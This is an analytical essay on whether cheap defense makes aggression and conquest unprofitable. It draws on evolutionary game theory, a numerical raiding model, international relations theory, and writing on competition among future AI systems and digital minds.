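# Does Cheap Defense Select Against Aggressive and Expansionist Strategies?

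## The argument and the terms it uses

The offense-defense balance is the amount of resources an attacker needs to succeed, relative to the amount the defender uses. Suppose a village keeps a hundred tonnes of grain in a storehouse with thick walls. The guards eat two tonnes a year, and raiders would use up a hundred and fifty tonnes' worth of food, weapons and men to get inside, so a raid would lose more than it gained. Now suppose the walls are thatch. A raid that uses two tonnes' worth of resources takes the whole store, and building walls strong enough to stop it would use more resources than the grain is worth. Villages that raid end up with the most grain, feed the most children and equip the next raid, while villages that only farm go hungry or start raiding. Raiding can spread in the second case even if the villagers are the same sort of people as in the first.

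Several writers on the long-run future draw a hopeful conclusion from contrasts like this one. If holding what one has takes far fewer resources than taking what others have, ruthless and conquest-minded actors should lose their advantage, and other values could survive competition without anyone suppressing it. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper from the Center for the Governance of AI, makes a closely related but broader argument that a strong defensive advantage might let local authorities ignore all competitive pressure, military or economic.

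A domain is defense-dominant when defending it takes far fewer resources than capturing or destroying it, and offense-dominant when the reverse is true. Beren Millidge (2025), an AI researcher who has written about hypothetical wars between galaxies, uses "defense-dominant" to mean that the attacker would need far more mass and energy to destroy the defender than the defender would need for protection. This ratio alone does not determine who wins. An attacker with a hundred times its victim's resources can spend ten units for each one the victim spends, win, and still end up with less than it had before. International relations scholars, notably Robert Jervis, have long used the same ratio to explain when states fight.

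Aggression means taking or destroying what another actor holds, or threatening to. Expansion means growing by replication or by claiming resources that nobody owns. A farmer who clears unowned forest expands without aggression, but one who burns out the neighbors and plows their fields expands by aggression. Much of the argument depends on this distinction, because walls protect the neighbors from the second farmer but don't keep the first from clearing forest.

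### Selection and fitness

Selection is the process by which strategies or values that gain more resources or copies become more common, whether or not anyone intends it. Fitness is the rate at which a strategy's share of resources or copies grows relative to its rivals'. Small differences in growth compound, so a group can lose most of its share without shrinking or being attacked. If two groups start at equal size and one grows at 3 percent a year and the other at 2, the faster group makes up about 73 percent of the total after a century. It would make up more than 99.99 percent after a thousand years if both could keep growing that long, though they would run out of land well before then.

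Assadi's main historical case is the spread of farming. Farming produced more food from a given piece of land than hunting and gathering did, so farming societies could support more people and tended to win when growing populations led to conflict with hunter-gatherers over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers migrated, died or took up farming themselves. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers. Assadi points out that no one chose this change, so it was not really the "terrible mistake" Jared Diamond called it. He uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future in which competition takes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen.

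The farming case also suggests what cheap defense might do. Farmers turned their extra food into extra land partly because larger numbers won fights. If forty foragers could easily have held their valley against a thousand farmers, calories per acre would have mattered less, at least in that valley. This is conjecture, and the foragers' children might have chosen to farm anyway.

The strength of selection depends on circumstances. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) lists rapid adaptation, many varied competitors, and intense economic or international competition as factors that increase it. Selection on modern societies looks weak by comparison. Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and looser rules would probably make those countries more competitive. He gives two reasons to doubt that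 selection will stay weak. First, incomes are now far above subsistence, but if a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, population growth may eventually use up the surplus. Second, technology now changes so fast that conditions shift before any set of institutions has time to take over, but this would no longer hold if technology stagnated.

### Strategies and values

A strategy is what an actor does, and values are what it wants. Actors with the same values can use different strategies, which makes the argument harder to state.

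The paperclip maximizer, a stock example in AI safety, is a mind that wants only as many paperclips as possible. Millidge expects that once every galaxy has an owner, such a mind would probably leave its neighbors alone, because invading them would use more energy than it gained and leave it with fewer paperclips. With the same values, it would invade if doing so gained more energy than it used.

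Groups with generous values can use aggression too. A religious order devoted to the sick might seize its neighbors' fields to pay for a hospital if seizing fields were easy and its rules allowed it. So making aggression unprofitable directly changes how groups act, whatever their values, and can change those values only indirectly.

Cheap defense does have such an indirect effect, because it changes how much a village loses by having scruples. When storehouses are thatched, a village that refuses on principle to raid gives up grain every season, so selection works against both the village and its principle. When storehouses have thick walls, the village loses nothing by refusing, because it had nothing to gain from raiding. But a village that loves raiding for its own sake loses fifty tonnes each time it raids a walled storehouse. Cheap defense therefore removes a handicap from peaceable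 values and puts one on bloodthirsty values. It leaves indifferent values roughly where they were, such as those of the paperclip maximizer, which uses violence only when it is useful.

Assadi distinguishes two ways competition can take choice away. It can settle into a stable set of practices that stay advantageous indefinitely. Or it can change what actors want, so that even if they later gain the power to choose, competition has already shaped what they would choose. He illustrates the second with digital minds that copy themselves easily and adapt to their work. Even without any attacks, uncontrolled competition might favor minds that are more focused and more afraid of underperforming. In an extreme case he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, it might favor minds with no conscious experience, if experience turns out not to help them work.

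### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Competition continues, and it rewards whatever gains resources.
2. Aggression spreads only while it pays, meaning that aggressors end up with more than they would have had by leaving others alone.
3. Cheap defense stops aggression from paying.
4. No remaining domain or threat restores the payoff.
5. Growth without aggression does not do the same work, so that peaceable actors do not lose out to whoever spreads fastest.
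6. What survives is better than what would otherwise have won.

The first three steps, if accepted, establish only that one kind of conquest becomes rarer, and all six are needed for the hopeful conclusion that good values can hold their own in open competition.

Competition might not continue at all. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper on whether a world of superintelligent AI systems would have one dominant power or several, bases its models on three quantities: the time an AI attacker needs to develop an attack, the time the defender needs to develop its defense, and how far the defender lags behind. Even very cheap defense could arrive too late, in which case a single winner would end the competition before premise 3 applies. Competition might also continue with weak selection, as Assadi thinks it has lately. Ruthless strategies would then spread slowly even without cheap defense, so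 cheap defense would make less difference.

Rob Wiblin, presenting Millidge's analysis for the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, states the middle step of the argument: if the defender has the advantage, "violence won't pay and so it probably won't exist", or at least there won't be much of it. The weak spot is the word "pay". Millidge allows for attackers who fight out of ideological hatred and accept the losses, and for defenders too young or careless to have built defenses that would have taken few resources. Wiblin replies that an ideological attacker with a concrete goal could often achieve it with fewer losses through negotiation or trade. Selection also works against actors who keep fighting at a loss, because they lose ground to those who don't. But that only affects what becomes common in the long run, and these actors can still harm their neighbors in the meantime.

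The condition about other domains and threats matters because optimism about one kind of defense can mislead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a reason to expect defense to dominate between space settlements: great distances make attacks require more resources and remove some of the motives for them. The same paper warns that AI-enabled technologies could make blackmail and extortion much easier. Both could be true, because extortion is a form of coercion, which means gaining concessions by threatening harm without capturing anything by force. For example, a village with impregnable walls may still hand over half its grain to someone who can poison its well.

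The two groups growing at 2 and 3 percent already illustrated the problem of growth without aggression. Assadi describes a version in space, where agents that use resources only to reproduce and claim more territory gradually outcompete agents that also use them for other purposes. Agents that value only growth are the hard case here, and defense does not solve the problem as long as unclaimed territory remains.

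The remaining claim is that the survivors are better, which requires comparing a world with cheap defense to one without it. Cheap defense protects owners regardless of their values. Wiblin notes that whoever settles a galaxy first probably keeps it, so whether the result is good depends on who gets there first. Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, is more hopeful about what competition itself produces. He points out that plankton compete ferociously in a nearly uniform ocean and have not collapsed into a single super-plankton. One reason is frequency-dependent selection: when one type becomes very common, every other type gains by specializing against it, so its advantage fades. He also holds that kindness and the punishment of cheats exist because cooperating groups beat loners, and that this works where many agents have roughly equal power, deal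 with each other repeatedly and remember who cheated.

If Millidge is right, cheap defense should help, because an actor that cannot absorb its neighbors has to keep dealing with them. He does not make this link in the talk. Commenters on the transcript were not persuaded that the result would be good. One granted that machines might develop trust, reputation and coalitions, but saw no reason to be confident that these would include humans. The commenter added that corporations also have reputations and make agreements, yet a world containing only corporations would be a dead one. The objection seems strong, because whether the future is worth having depends on the survivors' values as well as on whether they cooperate.

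Each premise meets a different body of evidence:

| Premise | What bears on it | Sections |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Competition continues and rewards gains | The record of which societies lasted, and why | "Whether military technology has decided which societies survive" |
| 2. Aggression spreads only while it pays | The arithmetic of attack; arms races in nature | "When attacking stops paying"; "Predators, prey and what escalation between them shows" |
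| 3. Cheap defense stops it paying | Wars between states; the physics of war over great distances | "Offense and defense in international relations theory, and the evidence against it"; "War between stars and between galaxies" |
| 4. Nothing else restores the payoff | Extortion, malware, pathogens, single weak points | "Conquest, destruction and coercion have different costs"; "Cyber attack and cyber defense"; "Biological attack and biological defense"; "Whether one offense-dominant domain is enough" |
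| 5. Peaceful growth does not do the same work | Races to claim unowned resources | "Expansion without aggression" |
| 6. The survivors are better | Who holds power when defense becomes cheap | "Whether cheap defense protects good values or whoever is already in place" |

### Suppressing competition or changing what it rewards

People want the argument to work because the alternatives are unattractive. Assadi lists three conditions, any of which could in principle prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but that nobody wants. Strong multilateral coordination could ban them by agreement. A strong defensive advantage could let each community decide for itself.

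Agreements of this sort exist on a small scale. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licenses, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day, so that everyone got a turn at the good places. They monitored and enforced the rules themselves. But Alanya's fishers all wanted fish to remain in the sea. An actor that wants the contest for its own sake, or expects to win it, has much less to gain from an agreement.

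A world government does not need everyone's consent, which is useful but also frightening. To stop some value system from outcompeting the rest, it would have to find that system early and keep it small, which might mean controlling who may build weapons, settle new territory or create new minds. If its leaders turned out to be cruel or stupid, no outside rival would be left to expose their failings. Assadi leaves open whether the attempt is wise, because stopping competition from eroding values may be intractable and trying may increase other risks. Success on Earth also might not last. Even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny fraction of the time before the planet can no longer support life.

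Some people also distrust the impulse behind the remedy. The economist Robin Hanson, in *The Past and Future of Good and Evil*, traces it to small foraging bands, which used norms and governance to keep dangerous competition from undermining their shared values. He says he has heard people justify excess regulation in those terms all his life, and hears futurists talk the same way.

Cheap defense would avoid much of this dispute. It changes what competition rewards without stopping competition, so no one has to decide in advance which values deserve to survive or have the power to enforce that decision. But it would also protect the tyrant's choices along with everyone else's, which may be its largest drawback.

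Assadi considers three conditions: a world government, strong coordination and a strong defensive advantage. He estimates the chance that each one fails, given that the ones before it have failed, and multiplies these chances. If each were 60 percent, the chance that all three fail would be about 22 percent. He takes the product as a lower bound on the probability that humanity fails to choose its future, since a world government or a strong defense makes choice possible without guaranteeing it. Defensive advantage is the one condition that engineers might be able to bring about without first settling who should rule. Defensive accelerationism, Vitalik Buterin's program of speeding up technologies that favor defense and decentralization, is an attempt to do so.

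## When attacking stops paying

Two premises of the argument are that aggression spreads only while it gains more than it loses, and that cheap defense makes the losses outweigh the gains. Simple models can show what must be true for these premises to hold. Biologists built the first such models to explain why some animals hold back when they fight. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer bucks crash antlers together but don't attack when a rival turns away and exposes its side. If natural selection favors winners, one might expect these animals to fight to kill.

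The usual explanation for why animals limit their fighting had been that unlimited fighting would harm the species. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) looked for a reason why restraint would benefit the individual animal. They called a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once most of a population uses it, no rare alternative has more reproductive success. They programmed five strategies and simulated 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen possible pairings. Winning added 60 points to an animal's score, a serious injury subtracted 100, and short contests added a small bonus. Each dangerous move had a 10 percent chance of seriously injuring the opponent.

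The Hawk strategy, which makes only dangerous moves, earned 80 points against Mouse, which runs at the first dangerous move. Against another Hawk it lost 19.5 on average. Among Hawks, an animal that ran away did better than the Hawks, so a population of Hawks could not last. A population of Retaliators, which fight by the conventions until attacked and then hit back, was stable. Hawks lost 18.1 on average against Retaliators, while Retaliators earned 29 from each other.

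Two changes to the numbers in Maynard Smith and Price's model made Hawk successful. When they raised the chance of injury from each dangerous move to 90 percent, the first blow usually decided the fight and retaliation came too late. Hawk also became the best strategy when retreating unhurt was as bad for an animal as a serious injury, because it then had nothing to lose by fighting. A village faces the first condition if its neighbors can destroy it overnight, and the second if it will starve without a neighbor's grain.

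### Hawks, doves and owners

The better-known version of the game has only two strategies. In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) let each animal either escalate until it wins or gets hurt (Hawk), or display and retreat if the opponent escalates (Dove). The prize is worth V, and an injury is a loss of C. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets V and the Dove gets nothing. On average, two Doves get V/2 each, and two Hawks get (V − C)/2 each, since each Hawk is equally likely to win or be hurt.

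If the prize is worth more points (V) than an injury takes away (C), everyone ends up a Hawk. With V = 100 and C = 60, each Hawk averages 20 points, whereas a population of Doves would average 50, so aggression can spread through a whole population and leave every member worse off. If an injury takes away more than the prize is worth, the stable share of Hawks is V/C. With V = 20 and C = 100, Hawks settle at 20 percent of the population, and both types average 8 points.

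This complicates the idea that aggression spreads only while it benefits the aggressor, because the benefit depends on how common aggression already is. Doubling the loss from injury to 200 halves the share of Hawks to 10 percent, but no finite loss brings it to zero, because a lone Hawk among Doves meets no resistance and never gets hurt. Making fights more harmful therefore won't remove aggressors unless others are willing to fight them.

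Ownership can settle a contest without a fight. If one animal always finds the territory first and both know which one did, they can follow a strategy biologists call Bourgeois, which is to fight as the owner and yield as the intruder. When the territory is worth 20 points (V) and losing a fight subtracts 100 (C), animals that follow this rule average 10 points, since each wins half its contests and never fights. A Hawk among them gains 20 as an owner but loses 40 on average as an intruder, for an average loss of 10 across both roles. A Dove averages 5, so neither Hawks nor Doves can spread in this population.

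In contests where nobody can get hurt and the more persistent animal wins, the rule saves even more. Without it, the two contestants together waste, on average, as much time and energy as the prize is worth.

The rule supports first possession, in which whoever reaches a resource first holds it. In the basic model, though, the reverse rule, in which owners retreat and intruders take over, is just as stable. Maynard Smith and Parker argued that evolution would usually lead to respect for ownership where owners have more to gain from winning or an advantage in fighting. Cheap defense gives owners such an advantage, so it should make respect for ownership more likely to arise and easier to enforce. Maynard Smith and Parker also found that escalated fights return when contestants have imperfect information about which of them has the advantage.

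### The price of a raid

Hawks and Doves can only fight or not fight, but raiders can decide how much effort to put into a raid. Economists describe this with a contest success function, which turns each side's effort into a chance of winning. If the attacker's effort is A, the defender's effort is D, and k is a defensive multiplier that makes each unit of defense count as much as k units of attack, the attacker wins with probability A/(A + kD). At k = 3, an attacker needs three times the defender's effort for an even chance.

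If the prize is worth V, a raid earns V × A/(A + kD) − A on average. Each extra unit of effort raises the chance of winning by less than the one before, so the raider should stop when another unit would add only one unit of expected gain. This happens at A = √(VkD) − kD, where the raid earns (√V − √(kD))² on average. Once kD reaches V, the best effort is zero.

In this hypothetical example, the store holds 100, guarding it takes 10, and a village that goes raiding gives up 20 of its own production.

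| Multiplier k | Raider's best effort | Chance of success | Average profit from the raid | Profit after lost production | Guard that makes a raid worthless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.6 | 68% | 46.8 | +26.8 | 100 |
| 2 | 24.7 | 55% | 30.6 | +10.6 | 50 |
| 3 | 24.8 | 45% | 20.5 | +0.5 | 33.3 |
| 5 | 20.7 | 29% | 8.6 | −11.4 | 20 |
| 10 | 0 | none | 0 | −20 | 10 |

Raids bring a net gain until k reaches 10. But if raiders strike farming and raiding villages equally often, both kinds lose the same amount to raids, and the difference between them is the net gain from raiding minus the 20 of lost production. That difference turns negative at a k of about 3.1. Between 3.1 and 10, raiding villages can still gain from each raid but fall behind farming villages, so selection acts against raiding.

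The threshold moves if raiders agree not to raid each other. At k = 5, a raid takes an average of 29.3 from its victim, and under this truce only farmers bear that loss. Once raiders make up more than about 28 percent of the villages, farmers lose more to raids than raiders lose by neglecting their fields. Raiding then spreads even though each raid earns less than farming would. The farmers could prevent this by doubling their guard to 20, which at k = 5 makes raids worthless.

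Owners can choose their guard this way whenever raiders see it before deciding whether to attack. At k = 1, the owner does best to spend 25 on guards. Raiders still attack and win half the time, and the owner keeps an average of only 25 of its 100 after paying the guards. From k = 2 upward, the owner does best to spend V/k, which stops raids entirely. That is half the store at k = 2, a tenth at k = 10 and a fiftieth at k = 50.

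A modest defensive advantage can be enough to stop raids, but at that level peaceful villages must devote much of their resources to guarding. A larger advantage mainly reduces that burden, which leaves them more to live on and grow with. Even strong walls don't solve the problems of faster expansion and extortion.

### Many rivals or one

In the village example, the number of villages stays fixed. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, the economist Hirshleifer (1995) asked when a system of armed rivals lasts. By anarchy he meant a system in which participants can seize and defend resources with no authority above them. His examples include gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago, miners and claim jumpers in the California gold rush, and male elephant seals fighting over females. Each contestant divides its effort between producing from what it has and fighting to gain or keep resources.

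Hirshleifer found that anarchy lasts only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns, which he expressed as a low "decisiveness parameter". Incomes must also stay above the minimum a contestant needs to survive. Otherwise anarchy gives way either to an organized system such as hierarchy or to what he called amorphy, in which nobody holds resources and everyone consumes them on the move. Fish in the open sea live this way because their food moves around too much to be worth defending.

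The decisiveness of fighting can determine whether a larger group's lead shrinks or grows into a near-monopoly. Suppose two groups hold 60 and 40 percent of the resources and spend the same fraction of them on fighting. Each season, the resources are divided again in the ratio of the two fighting efforts, raised to the power of the decisiveness parameter. When the parameter is 0.5, the larger group's share falls from 60 percent to 55 after one season and 52.5 after two. When it is 2, the share rises to 69 percent, then 84, then 96 over three seasons.

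Decisiveness is separate from the defensive multiplier, and cheap defense helps less when decisiveness is high. If defenders win three times out of four at equal effort and an attacker triples its effort, the attacker's chance of winning rises from 25 percent to 37 percent when decisiveness is 0.5, 50 percent when it is 1, and 75 percent when it is 2. A small community next to a large one therefore needs low decisiveness as well as a high defensive multiplier.

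A defender must also have enough left to survive after it has paid for its defenses. In the village example, a guard that stops all raids at k = 2 leaves the village 50 of its 100. If the village needs 60 to survive, it will die out without losing a fight unless k is at least 2.5.

### Why a partial shift toward defense can hurt

Judging by the village model, every increase in k helps the peaceful. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, argue that for states this holds only over part of the range of k. They extend a model from Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, in which two states repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. A war permanently eliminates the loser, so the winner no longer needs an army. Bressler and colleagues use the contest formula above but apply the multiplier to the attacker's effort,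 so their multiplier is 1/k.

When defense has a large advantage, a small army is enough to deter an attack, and both states live well. As the advantage shrinks, each state has to spend more on arms to deter the other. Eventually neither can afford a large enough army, and war becomes the only equilibrium. Up to this point, the result matches the usual view that offensive advantage is bad for everyone.

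Once war is certain, a further shift toward offense reduces the resources that war consumes, partly because extra arms have the most effect when neither side has an advantage. If both sides choose their effort at the same time for a prize of 100, the contest formula gives a best effort of 25 each when neither has an advantage (k = 1), but only 8.3 each when one has a tenfold advantage (k = 10 or one-tenth). When attackers have that advantage, striking first matters more than having a somewhat larger army.

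The second reason is that wars end sooner when offense has the advantage. Bressler and colleagues treat a war as a series of operations, each of which either decides the war or ends in stalemate, and they assume stalemates become rarer as offense improves. With a tenfold offensive advantage, one operation in eleven ends in stalemate, so a war takes about 1.1 operations on average. The average rises to two when neither offense nor defense has an advantage, and to eleven when defense has a tenfold advantage.

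They find that welfare follows a U-shape as offensive advantage grows. It is highest when defense has a strong advantage, second highest when offense does, and lowest in between. Moving from a tenfold offensive advantage to parity triples the effort each side puts into the war and nearly doubles the number of operations. If parity still doesn't deter attacks, the states fight more intensely without gaining peace.

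Bressler and colleagues illustrate their model with Napoleon's campaigns and the unification of Japan. In 1805 Napoleon invaded Austria with the 210,000 men he already had and occupied Vienna in just over two months. Against Russia, where distance and poor farmland favored the defender, he spent half of 1812 building an army of 685,000 and lost most of it. In Japan, castles and loosely organized armies had kept warlords from conquering one another for over a century. Siege cannon and permanent armies then let three successive leaders unify the country, and a long peace followed. These cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they are weak evidence that the pattern is general.

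Even if the pattern holds, "welfare" in this model means the combined payoff of the two states, and the loser gets nothing from then on. Strong offense ranks second partly because conquest eliminates one rival, which saves the resources spent on rivalry. Someone who wants many different values to survive has much less reason to rank that outcome second. They should still worry about the middle of the range, where wars last longer and one rival disappears anyway.

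In the model, attacking can also be worthwhile when defense has the advantage. Bressler and colleagues call this case Rope-a-Dope, after Muhammad Ali's tactic of letting George Foreman tire himself out by punching. Each state would rather be attacked than attack, but would rather attack than remain at peace. This can happen when peace is expensive.

In an invented example, two states each have an income of 1 a year and dispute issues worth 0.2 a year. Conquered territory is worth 0.5 a year to the victor, a war costs the victor 0.1 a year forever, and each state values next year's income at 90 percent of this year's. If both states spend 0.2 a year on arms, an attack pays only if its chance of success is above 57 percent. If both spend 0.4, the threshold falls to 44 percent, because victory ends the military spending. At that level of spending, attacking an equally armed state pays even when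 k is 1.25.

Nazi Germany's rearmament is their historical example of an expensive peace. Military spending rose from 1 percent of national output in 1933 to 20 percent by 1938. A senior army administrator warned that completing the program without going to war would have dire economic consequences. Hitler wanted conquest anyway, so the case shows at most that the cost of arming added to the pressure for war.

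One exception doesn't depend on k. If even the victor would lose more in a war than victory is worth, nobody should attack, however good the odds. With the invented numbers and arms spending of 0.2, this happens when the victor's losses from a war exceed 0.73 a year forever. Bressler and colleagues suggest that nuclear weapons may have put many of today's states in this position. They add that their model ignores accidental nuclear war and the harm a nuclear war would do to other countries.

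### Surprise, mistakes, fanatics and large armies

In the village example, raiders know how strong the guard is, and the whole guard is at its post when they arrive. A surprise attack breaks the second assumption. If half the guard is asleep, a store protected by k = 10 and a guard of 10 is as exposed as it would be with k = 5 and the full guard awake, and a raid that earned nothing now earns 8.6. Villages can keep a larger guard awake, but then they have to support it every night.

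Surprise also gives a defender less time to learn, and a defensive advantage that takes a year to build is little help to a country that can be overrun in six weeks. Armies do adjust when offense becomes strong, and Bressler and colleagues describe how Soviet defenses improved after the disasters of 1941. The Soviet Union had room to retreat, so it could survive repeated defeats while it adapted. France fell in 1940 before it could make similar changes.

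Mistaken attacks do harm even when they are unprofitable. Suppose a raider believes k is 1 when it is really 10. It spends 21.6 and has an 18 percent chance of winning. On average it loses 3.8, while its victim loses 17.8, nearly five times as much. Such errors are common in war, and Bressler and colleagues say leaders have more often overestimated the strength of offense than underestimated it. Japan's invasion of Korea in 1592 and Iraq's invasion of Iran in 1980 both began with expectations of a quick victory and turned into years of attrition.

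Fanatics value the prize at more than its material worth. If a raider values a store of 100 at 400, then at k = 10 it will spend 100 for an even chance of taking the store from a guard of 10. On average, the raider and the village each lose 50 in material terms. Deterring the raider would take a guard of 40. Fanatical raiders' losses should make them rarer over time, unless others start giving way to them.

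Maynard Smith and Price noticed that the best reply to a Hawk is to retreat at once, so an animal can gain by seeming uncontrollably violent. They gave musth in male elephants as a possible example. During this periodic state, glands secrete a dark fluid down the face and other elephants keep away. Cheap defense should reduce this advantage, since an owner behind good walls has less reason to back down.

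A large army can profit from attacking even if its leaders are sane and well informed. The village example counts the full cost of the raiding force against a single raid. Suppose instead that the force survives and raids nine other villages, so that each raid bears only a tenth of its cost. The tenfold defensive advantage then cancels out, and each raid earns (√V − √(kD/10))². An army of about 216 again earns 46.8 from the store that no single raid could profitably attack, and it wins two times out of three. The ten villages could respond by sharing a mobile guard, but they would have to agree on who pays for it and whom it protects first.

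## Offense and defense in international relations theory, and the evidence against it

The mobile guard that protects ten villages could also attack an eleventh. Its members may only want to keep their own grain, but the eleventh village can't be sure of that, so it hires more guards, which gives the ten a reason to worry. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) contrasts this with life inside a country, where people can put bars on their windows without threatening their neighbors.

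One of his examples is a British army memo from 1903 about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage, and if only Russia did, Russia would gain an offensive advantage. If both did, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off. The officer who wrote the memo still favored building, because letting Russia build alone would be worse. He did not mention the possibility that neither side would build.

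The security dilemma can also push satisfied states into expansion. Britain wanted secure routes to India, so it wanted control of the land beside them, and then of the land beside that. Arthur Balfour complained that every five years or so he found "a new sphere which we have got to guard", and that the gateways of India kept getting farther from India.

### Jervis's four worlds

Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether offense or defense has the advantage and on whether states can tell their rivals' offensive weapons from defensive ones.

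He split the advantage into two questions, one about money and one about timing. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. Suppose two states have weapons that can be used for attack or defense, and each state adds 50 cents for every dollar the other adds. An initial increase of $100 leads to increases of $50, then $25, and the arms race dies out at a total of about $200. If offsetting each dollar takes $1.50, the increases are $100, $150, $225 and keep growing.

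In a crisis, a state may do better with the forces it already has by striking first or by waiting and absorbing an attack. Two states that would both gain from striking first may end up fighting even if neither wanted a war.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| States can't tell offensive weapons from defensive ones | The most dangerous world. Peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors and may have to strike first. | The dilemma is milder. Peaceful states can usually find levels of arms that don't gravely threaten each other. |
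| States can tell them apart | Aggression is possible, but peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors and get some warning. | The safest world. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons, and aggressors give themselves away by buying them. |

Jervis thought that in most periods of history defense had the advantage, but weapons could be used for either attack or defense. Fortifications usually favored the defender, but the armies and mobile guns that supported them could also attack. Europe before the First World War came closer to the most dangerous world, largely because most leaders expected the next war to be quick and fairly cheap, as Bismarck's had been, and each side hurried to move first. Trenches and machine guns then stopped their offensives. Jervis argued that those years would have belonged to the safest world if leaders had understood the weapons they already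 had.

Jervis wrote that in this safest world, the loss of force as a way of changing things would probably "freeze the distribution of values". By values he seems to have meant things that states prize, such as territory and influence, rather than moral outlooks. The phrase still fits the earlier point that cheap defense protects owners whatever their moral outlook. He added that aggression becomes nearly impossible if the defensive advantage is large enough and states are roughly equal in size. In the village example, an army big enough to raid ten villages in turn overcame a tenfold defensive advantage.

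### Why easy conquest might lead to war

Van Evera (1998) argues in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* that war is far more likely when conquest is easy, and gives ten reasons. The simplest is that attacks take fewer resources and succeed more often, which tempts even fairly benign states. Fear also drives expansion, because a state that can't hold its borders wants wider ones, along with its neighbors' high ground and raw materials. Such a state fights harder to stop its neighbors from making even small gains, because those can lead to larger ones.

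Surprise is also more valuable when attackers need a smaller advantage to conquer. Suppose a surprise attack turns a defender's two-to-one advantage into a two-to-one disadvantage. This matters little if attackers need three to one to conquer, but it can decide the war if they need only 1.5 to one.

Easy conquest also increases the rewards for cheating on agreements, so states break their promises more often, hide their plans and negotiate less. Van Evera describes states that become aggressors because their neighbors are aggressors, until no state accepts the status quo. These states change their strategy but not necessarily their values.

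Van Evera tested the theory on Europe since 1789, ancient China, and the United States since 1789. He reports that the cases support it, and that beliefs about the offense-defense balance had larger effects than the balance itself. Like Bressler and colleagues, he thinks leaders tend to overestimate the strength of offense. If so, cheap defense may do little to prevent wars until leaders notice it.

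Van Evera's tests depend on his broad definition of the offense-defense balance, which includes alliances and diplomacy as well as weapons and geography. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, objected to this breadth in Van Evera's earlier work. That work attributed peace in nineteenth-century Europe mostly to the willingness of Britain, and later Bismarck, to oppose aggressors. If such diplomacy counts as defense, the claim that defense prevents war means little more than that states that try to avoid war have fewer wars.

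Allies arguably count as part of a state's defense, since an ally's army can stop an invader as well as a wall can. But states form alliances through diplomacy, so evidence that depends on alliances gives little support to the hope that better defensive technology would keep the peace.

### Defining and measuring the balance

Scholars disagreed about the meaning of "offense-defense balance" long before they tested the theory. In a 1984 review, the political scientist Jack Levy showed that writers had used the term for the ease of taking territory, the character of weapons, the resources each side must spend and the incentive to strike first. Offense can have the advantage by one of these definitions but not by another. For example, a missile in a vulnerable silo may give both sides a strong reason to strike first, but it can't occupy territory.

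Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, propose measuring the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. For an even chance of success, this ratio equals the multiplier k in the village example. An attacker that wants a three-in-four chance must spend three times as much, so at k = 3 the ratio rises from 3 to 9. Comparing the ratio across cases therefore requires stating the chance of success.

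Glaser and Kaufmann also assume that both sides use their forces as well as they can. Fearon notes that tanks are conventionally thought to have favored offense in the 1930s but defense decades later on the border between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, when both sides relied on them. If tanks favor defense when both sides use them well, Germany succeeded in 1940 because it was more powerful than states that used them badly. That is different from an offensive advantage, because any state may do well by attacking a weak or unprepared opponent.

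The offense-defense balance is hard to measure even when scholars agree on its definition. In the nineteenth century, railways moved armies faster and rifles killed soldiers faster, and nobody has a good way to add up the two effects. The balance also varies between pairs of states, since the English Channel protects Britain from France but not Germany. Fearon concluded that it is virtually impossible to find the overall balance of a period by looking at its weapons and doctrines. According to a review from Air University Press, Richard Betts and other critics call the combined measure a "gross megavariable" that also leaves out how strong states are and what they want.

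Glaser and Kaufmann avoid some of these problems by looking at one pair of states at a time. Fearon finds this persuasive, because military planners already estimate how large a force they would need against a particular opponent. But if every pair has its own offense-defense balance, it is harder to explain why one century has more wars than another. This matters less for the argument about cheap defense, because a community needs protection from its own likely attackers, and a world average is a poor measure of that threat.

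### Weapons and the armies that use them

In *Grasping the Technological Peace*, Lieber questions the idea that some inventions favor offense and others favor defense. He examines railways, the revolution in artillery and small arms, tanks, and nuclear weapons. Scholars usually class railways and tanks as offensive because they let armies move faster, and rapid-firing guns as defensive because they make movement deadly.

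Railways are hard to classify as offensive or defensive. They can carry an invading army to the frontier quickly, but Fearon notes that a retreating defender can destroy the track behind it and use the rest of the network to bring up reinforcements. Firepower is just as hard to classify. One historian he cites partly credits heavier artillery for the quick victories of the late nineteenth century, but artillery also helped produce the deadlock of the First World War.

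In *Military Power*, the defense analyst Stephen Biddle argues that how armies use their forces matters more than what weapons they have. Attackers can survive modern firepower by spreading out, using cover and moving in small groups while their own guns keep the defenders' heads down. Defenders can blunt large attacks by holding ground in depth and keeping reserves. Many armies lack the training to do either.

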